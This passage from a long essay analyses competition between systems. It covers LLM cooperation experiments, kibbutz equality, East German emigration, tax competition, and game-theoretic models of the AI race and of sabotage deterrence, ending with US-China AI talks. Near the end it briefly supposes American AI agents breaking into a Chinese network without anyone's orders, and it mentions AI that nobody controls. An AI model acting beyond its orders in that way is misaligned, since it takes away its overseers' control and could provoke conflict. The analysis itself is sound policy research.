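The models cooperated much more when the rules made it worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without any special arrangement, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Showing them a new partner's record raised this to between 23% and 32%, and repeated play with the same partner raised it to 59%. A mediator that would act for any player who delegated the decision to it raised it to 70%, and contracts in which players paid each other for cooperating raised it to 80%.

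They then applied a version of the replicator equation, so that models with higher scores became more common. Without a special arrangement, selection among the six models reduced the achieved gain from 7% to 2%. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, selection among the same models raised it to 99% or more. This supports Millidge's view that competition can favour cooperation, but only where cheating brings no advantage.

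*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) provides similar evidence. In a game where cooperating was also the best selfish choice, the newer reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time. They also gave more weight to a partner's strategy than models without reasoning did.

Language models are poor stand-ins for human migrants, though. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a repeated public goods game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. People's contributions usually fall as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also kept cooperating in the final round, even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that they responded to the general type of game and did not update their beliefs during play. The experiments are therefore more useful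 as evidence about future societies of AI agents than about people.

The effect of movement also depends on what the choosers want. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) models players who can gradually change the game they are playing. It starts from the 144 possible games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes. In a quarter of these games, both players have the same favourite outcome. Whoever earns more in the first game chooses a similar game to play next, and this repeats until no similar game looks better.

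If players cared only about their own payoff, half of the games where they stopped were win-win, twice the original share. If they also wanted to be as far ahead of the other player as possible, none were. The benefit for selfish players disappeared quickly as Frey and Atkisson added more players, because a game that suits the player who chooses it is then unlikely to suit everyone else. The model is very abstract, but it suggests one reason governments that want to be rich might settle on better arrangements than governments that want to be richer than their rivals.

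### Who left the kibbutz and who wanted to join

Israel's kibbutzim provide a much longer test, involving people's real careers. Jewish settlers founded the first one in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. By the mid-1990s, 268 kibbutzim had about 120,000 members. Traditionally, members owned no private property, shared all income equally and could leave at any time. Sinn's theory predicts that such communities should lose their best earners and attract low earners.

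Kibbutzim tended to lose their more skilled members and attract lower earners, but slowly. Abramitzky (2004), in *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, followed individuals from Israel's 1983 census to its 1995 census. Just over a fifth of kibbutz members left during those 12 years, and those with more education and skill were more likely to leave. The few city residents who joined a kibbutz had earned about 20% less than those who did not.

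The kibbutzim had ways to limit both problems. Applicants went through trial periods of a year or more before members voted on them, and from the mid-1980s a central organisation turned away people with very little education or skill. Members did share equally once admitted, so The Forward's *Why the idea of an egalitarian kibbutz was always a myth* goes too far in concluding from the screening that kibbutzim weren't egalitarian at all. But the screening does mean that the kibbutzim never tried to offer equality to everyone who wanted it.

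The kibbutzim relied on common ownership to discourage members from leaving. As Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". For many years they also discouraged higher education, especially in subjects such as law that would be useful elsewhere.

Laziness seems to have been a smaller problem than economists would expect. In four censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis. But in a 2005 survey, members of more equal kibbutzim had a lower opinion of the work ethic around them, though they were happier with the social atmosphere.

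### Why richer kibbutzim stayed more equal

Suppose half of a kibbutz's members could each earn 150 in the city and the other half 50, and that they produce just as much at home. If they share equally, everyone gets 100, so the high earners would gain 50 by leaving. Now suppose the kibbutz also owns land and factories that bring in 60 per member. Everyone gets 160, and nobody gains by leaving. In general, equal sharing can survive if

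y ≥ w_H − w̄

where y is the income from common property per member, w_H is what the best earners could make outside, and w̄ is the members' average earnings. If a crisis cuts y from 60 to 20, equal sharing provides only 120 each. The kibbutz can still keep its best earners by paying them 150, but that leaves 90 for the others.

Israel had such a crisis in the late 1980s. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, and a government programme to end high inflation unexpectedly left them poorer, some much more than others. New regulations also stopped them from borrowing from one another, so each had to depend on its own wealth. In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2007) used these differences to test the theory. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology also stayed more equal, but wealth explained more of the variation. Community size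 made no difference.

By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim still shared everything equally. Most of the rest let members keep part of what they earned and pooled the remainder as a safety net. Pupils in the kibbutzim that changed got better grades and became less likely to drop out, presumably because education could now raise their own income.

The crisis is a good test because it was sudden, but other explanations remain possible. Richer kibbutzim may also have had better managers or more loyal members. Braude (2019), reviewing Abramitzky's 2018 book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, adds that kibbutzim relied heavily on farming and traditional manufacturing, which both struggled from the 1980s, and that they lost much of their political support. Braude also notes that insurance lasted longer than equality. Free movement limited how far most kibbutzim could share income once they had little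 common wealth to keep people there, but it did not destroy them.

### East Germany with and without the Wall

East Germany could not screen its citizens or offer them enough to stay. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the government closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. Around half were under 25, and many were doctors, engineers or skilled workers trained at state expense. The planned economy lasted another 28 years after the border closed, which suggests that open borders had threatened it more urgently than its inefficiency did.

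In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria, and tens of thousands left within weeks. Protests grew at home, some with the slogan "We're staying here". About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, and the Wall opened a month later. Hirschman had expected exit to weaken protest. In 1993 he wrote that it had done so in East Germany for decades, as critics left or the government expelled them, but that in 1989 the departures had encouraged those who remained to speak out. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim later compared East German districts and found that emigration increased protest up to a point, after which too many potential protesters had left.

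The exodus frightened the East German government partly because hospitals and factories could not run without the people who were leaving. The government was willing to part with people it did not need, and between 1963 and 1989 it released more than 30,000 political prisoners to West Germany in return for payments worth over three billion marks. A government with AGI might see most of its citizens as people it does not need. It would then have no need for a wall, but it would also have little reason to reform when people threatened to leave.

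### Taxes on people and profits

High earners in democracies move less than politicians often fear. Cristobal Young and colleagues found in 2016 that 2.4% of American millionaires moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. Millionaires tend to have families, local businesses and clients that discourage them from moving. Foreigners, who have already left home, respond more to taxes. In a 2013 study of European football, Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez found that a 1% rise in the share of income that players kept after tax increased the number of foreign players by about 1%, but domestic players by only 0.15%.

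A simple formula shows what this means for taxation. If the number of taxpayers is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e measures how readily people move, the rate that raises the most revenue is

t = 1/(1 + e)

Counting only people who move, that is 87% for the domestic players and 50% for the foreign ones. Governments have noticed the difference. Denmark introduced a low flat tax for highly paid foreigners in 1991, and their number roughly doubled. Denmark kept its high taxes on Danes, so competition for mobile people changed only part of its system.

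Profits move more easily than people because a company can often shift them on paper without moving a factory. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. They reported that the average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. This is roughly what Sinn's theory predicts and one reason governments agreed on a global minimum tax.

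But social spending in rich countries still rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 20% in recent years. Governments could lower taxes on mobile profits because they raised most of their money from wages and consumption, and most workers stayed where they were. AI could remove this option. If wages shrink and capital earns nearly all income, a state will have to tax the most mobile part of its economy or find something less mobile to tax, such as land. The formula gives a maximum rate of 20% when e is 4 and only 10% when e is 9.

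### Competing for data centres and researchers

American states already compete for AI companies' buildings more than for their workers. Most exempt data centres from sales tax on equipment. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of such subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in revenue. Texas had raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

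A typical large data centre employs only about 50 people once it is running, according to a 2024 report by Virginia's legislative auditors. It can still bring in a lot of local property tax, and in one Virginia locality tax from data centres made up 31% of revenue. In 2019 the auditors estimated that data centre companies would have made 90% of their investment elsewhere without the state's tax exemption. If so, Virginia gained by offering the exemption, but much of that gain came at the expense of other states.

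Countries are making similar offers. In its February 2026 budget, India proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. Developers also need chips, electricity and permission to build, and residents can refuse. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Developers choose places with cheap power and few objections. This competition rewards a government for treating its people well only where investors want stable laws or residents can veto a project.

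Elite researchers are the main exception, because countries still compete for them as people. Of the researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 top Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there. Freedom, pay and good colleagues probably helped keep them.

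That advantage is not secure. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for many skilled workers, and the following month China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers. Like East Germany, China also restricts the exit of the people it most wants to keep. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and Beijing vetoed the sale of Manus to Meta, which prevented the company from completing its departure. But these are only a few thousand people, and a country may have less reason to please even them if AI takes over more of the research.

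### Migrants who bring only a claim

A migrant who works usually adds to a country's output and pays tax. In a fully automated economy, a migrant without capital would add almost nothing and might still expect a share. Suppose a country of 10 million people receives $500 billion a year from AI and divides it equally, so each person gets $50,000. If a million people arrive and share in the payments, each person's payment falls to about $45,500. Citizens then have a financial reason to keep newcomers out, much as the kibbutzim turned away applicants who would bring in less than they cost.

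Alaska pays its residents a dividend from oil. Its original plan favoured those who had arrived early, with $50 for each adult for every year of residence since 1959. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and Alaska has since paid equal dividends to everyone who meets a short residence requirement. No court can force independent countries to treat newcomers equally. The Gulf monarchies very rarely grant foreign workers citizenship, which brings a share of the oil wealth.

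An experiment with AI agents suggests one way communities might come to exclude people. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language models write and vote on laws for a shared fishery. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that everyone survived from 52.5% to 75%. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, the agents often proposed expulsion laws but then voted them down. The same law passed 8% of the time if a preview immediately named who would be expelled, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Human voters may also find it easier to approve a strict immigration rule than to deport a neighbour.

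Rapid growth would make it cheaper for a country to be generous to newcomers. If newcomers received a fixed $50,000 each instead of an equal share, a million of them would cost the country 10% of its AI income. If that income grew tenfold, they would cost 1%. But people who want to leave a bad system would depend on the goodwill of a better one, and the best systems would have the most applicants. Tiebout's sorting would then work mainly for people who own capital, since they would bring their income with them.

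The way a country shares its AI wealth therefore affects whether its people can leave. In the kibbutz formula, once nobody earns anything from work, w_H and w̄ are both zero, and a community can share equally without losing its best earners. A national fund that paid only residents would keep them equal, but it would also discourage them from leaving, as the kibbutz's common property did, because anyone who emigrated would lose everything. If citizens owned shares outright, as under universal basic capital, they could take those shares abroad, which would give other countries a reason to admit them. Each person who left would take part of the country's wealth, leaving it less to offer those who stayed.

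## Whether rivals can agree to limit the race

If every American state taxed data centres, most would collect more revenue and still get about as many data centres as they do now. A state that did this alone would lose investment to its neighbours. Countries that build advanced AI have a similar problem with safety. They might all prefer a slower and more careful race, but each fears being the only one to slow down.

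### When holding back pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, reduces this problem to a single choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a careful pace or to race. Whichever builds it first gets the larger prize. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that races alone has better odds. If either races, both suffer a loss c, which stands for the added danger of misuse, war or AI that nobody controls.

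If the first country gets 10, the second gets 2, and a country that races alone wins 75% of the time, the expected payoffs depend on c.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 7 beats 6 and 5 beats 3. Both end up with 5, although they could have had 6 by both holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, because 6 beats 5, but race if it expects the rival to race. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

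A simple formula gives the amount of trust that restraint requires. Let g be what a country gains by racing, before subtracting c. In this example g is 2 whatever the rival does. Holding back is the better choice if the country thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least

g/c

The required level of trust is 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10, so governments need less trust the more dangerous they think racing is. When c is 1, the formula gives 200%, so no amount of trust is enough.

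Nobody knows the true value of c, but Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on it, which may be the least realistic part of the model. If American leaders estimate c at 1 and Chinese leaders estimate it at 3, the Americans will race, and the Chinese will have to race too.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries may hold back if they can respond to cheating. Suppose they agree that if either one races, both will race from then on. Let δ be the probability that nobody builds AGI before the cheating comes to light. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, T is the payoff for cheating alone, R for mutual restraint and P for a race. A cheat gets T if AGI arrives in time and P if it doesn't, so restraint pays if

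R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs for c = 1, δ must be at least 50% for the agreement to hold. δ, the measure of patience, depends on how far away governments think AGI is and how quickly they can detect cheating. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year and cheating takes a year to discover, δ is 80% and the agreement holds. If discovery takes four years, δ is 41% and the agreement fails.

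This version leaves out the profits that countries earn from ordinary AI on the way to AGI. Abraham and colleagues include these profits, which make restraint easier if two careful countries earn more than two racing ones. The model also assumes that racing doesn't bring AGI any sooner. If it does, a country that cheats is more likely to reach AGI before anyone notices.

### More teams, more information and more rules

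*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

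If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. A team's carelessness adds to the danger only if that team wins. With more competitors each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. The table gives the probability of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, meaning that ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

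| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Less hostility lowers it. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that have no information drops from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust and merging teams, although they find that extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk when each knows only its own ability. Merging has a drawback for anyone who values coexistence, because the safest number of teams in this model is one, and a single worldwide AI project would be close to a singleton.

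The result about information depends on even the smallest lead being enough to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. In this model, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this often outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. AI companies still overtake one another every few months, so small leads don't seem decisive yet. Governments would therefore probably be safer if they knew more about each other's progress. That could change if AI sped up its own development enough for a lead of a few months to decide who wins.

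Emery and colleagues also modeled a race in which the losers' AI can cause disasters. This made the race more dangerous, because teams that are behind take more risks and each team relies on the others to be careful.

Rules can do harm if a government misjudges the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated developers who copy whoever is doing best. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones (s is now speed, not safety), but with probability p a disaster wipes out their gains. When the main prize is near and much larger than everyday profits, safety rules help only if

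1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

Below this range, developers as a group gain more from speed than they lose from disasters, so rules make them worse off. Above it, carelessness is so risky that it doesn't spread even without rules. Within it, carelessness takes over even though developers would all be better off being careful.

The 3 in the upper limit comes from adding up what a developer gets against a careful rival and against a careless one. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of half a prize. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, which is three times as much, and gets it s times as fast. If carelessness makes work 1.5 times as fast, rules help when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. This range widens with more competitors. When the prize is far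 off, Han and colleagues find cases in which governments should encourage risk-taking instead.

A disaster risk of just under 33% counts as acceptable in this model because the losses fall only on the developers. Han and colleagues found similar results when the prize was near and the losses were shared among everyone in the race, but the model still left out harm to people outside it. If a disaster could kill people who never entered the race, rules would be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

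In June, RAND published Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. It finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that each country's best policy is sabotage. Powerful new weapons, the chance to strike first and repeated play all make the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, repetition can help because countries can punish cheating. It could hurt if, for example, the winner of one round used its gains to cripple the loser in the next. The two RAND papers agree on what could make restraint possible. In Root's model, conditions for cooperation appear once the countries face existential and systemic risks that build up, and cooperation would aim to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

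### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not make the attempt. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres.

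Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this arrangement already exists and that states should make it more stable. Governments could tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a harmless project. They reject a simple moratorium because nobody could verify it, and a state that suspected others of cheating would have little reason to stop.

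IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument that sabotage will deter the United States into three steps. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it would have to act on that fear, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the earlier ones, deterrence would have about a 34% chance of working. The paper also separates whether sabotage will deter the United States from whether people should want it to, since someone could believe that China would attack American data centres and still think it a terrible way to keep the peace.

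Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. This would be especially hard for China, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power spread over many sites, and a country months behind in AI for cybersecurity would have to break into systems defended by better AI. Mazarr would instead rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and making societies more resilient.

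Timing is another weakness of relying on sabotage. A nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, but a state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, based on guesses about hidden research. It might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over an ordinary product if it didn't. Even a successful attack might gain only a few months, since the victim could keep copies of its model elsewhere and buy new chips.

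Deterrence by sabotage also requires data centres to stay vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted their defences against each other's missiles. AI companies have strong reasons to improve their security against thieves and criminals, and the same measures would protect them from saboteurs. If deterrence worked anyway, it would preserve several great powers, but countries with no means of sabotage would have no say in what those powers did.

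### What earlier agreements had to verify

Nuclear arms control let two opposed systems limit a contest without either having to adopt the other's rules. In a 1972 joint statement of principles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their different ideologies and social systems were no obstacle to normal relations. Both countries kept their own arrangements for property, elections and censorship while limiting weapons that each could count.

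The first agreements to limit nuclear missiles relied on satellites, which could show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Later agreements required inspections on the ground. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

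The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Abraham and colleagues also mention as a case of restraint between rivals, is better evidence of what happens without verification. It included no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Unlike missile silos, germ weapons laboratories can look like ordinary medical laboratories.

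Arms control did not limit the other ways systems compete, and the Soviet system collapsed the same year the last of those intermediate-range missiles were destroyed.

The global minimum corporate tax deals with the movement of capital. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they earn them. Each country can still set its own tax rates and decide how to spend the money, but it has less reason to fear that a neighbour will lure its companies away with a rate near zero.

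The agreement needs little trust because other countries can collect the tax that a haven gives up. Suppose a company makes $100 million in a haven and pays 5% tax there, or $5 million. Its home country may charge another $10 million, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates may collect the money under a backup rule. Since the company pays 15% in any case, the haven may as well charge the full rate itself. Verification is also much less intrusive than for missiles. Companies report their profits and taxes country by country, and tax offices share the reports and check them against audited accounts.

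The United States has nevertheless won a large exemption. In 2025 Congress considered new taxes on investors from countries that applied the backup rule to American companies. The other members of the G7 group of rich democracies then agreed to exempt American multinationals from both that rule and the home-country charge, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. The United States keeps its own minimum tax on foreign profits, and countries can still impose a 15% minimum on what American companies earn within their borders. The exemption matters because most of the companies likely to profit most from AI are American. The rules also exclude some profit from the minimum tax, in proportion to a company's payroll, buildings and equipment, so governments can still use low taxes to compete for data centres.

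The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and the technology is widely used in the economy. Inspectors then have to see so much to detect cheating that they also learn valuable secrets. In this respect AI looks more like germ laboratories than missile silos, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's software or plan air strikes.

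A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check than a limit on how people use trained models. Such runs need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and nearly all the chips pass through factories in Taiwan. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. A minimum tax on AI profits would be easier to check than either limit, because companies already keep accounts.

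### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have talked about AI several times in 2026, but they have put little in writing. They discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials from the two countries discussed AI in September while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. A public rejection makes restraint harder even if officials disagree with it, because Chinese leaders have to guess whether the United States will hold back.

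After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments published nearly the same two commitments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's version, which refers to AI instead of superintelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) added that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

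If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without anyone's orders, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. But neither commitment limits what the two countries may build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it meant. The talks also covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips just before the meeting.

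The most specific promise came a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how this would work. Verification would be very difficult, because outside observers cannot tell whether an officer weighed a strike carefully or simply approved a machine's recommendation.

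The trust formula suggests that the two governments could agree on safeguards to stop their AI from helping terrorists make a virus, even if they trusted each other very little. Neither would gain much by allowing such help (a small g), and both could lose a great deal (a large c). A limit on the most capable models would be much harder to agree on, because each government expects to gain most by racing to build them.

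### Rivals who don't regret the race

All these agreements require both sides to regret the race, but Carlsmith's locust, which wants to expand for its own sake, does not regret it. If it doesn't mind the damage that racing does, its c is zero, and it will race whatever its rivals do. Its rivals then have to race too, even if they would all have held back without it.

Such a party might still sign a treaty while it was weak, and keep it for as long as inspectors could catch it cheating and the others stayed strong enough to punish it. If it found a way to hide its work, or grew until punishment no longer hurt, the others would have to contain it by force or outgrow it. Either course would push them to put power ahead of what they had wanted to protect.
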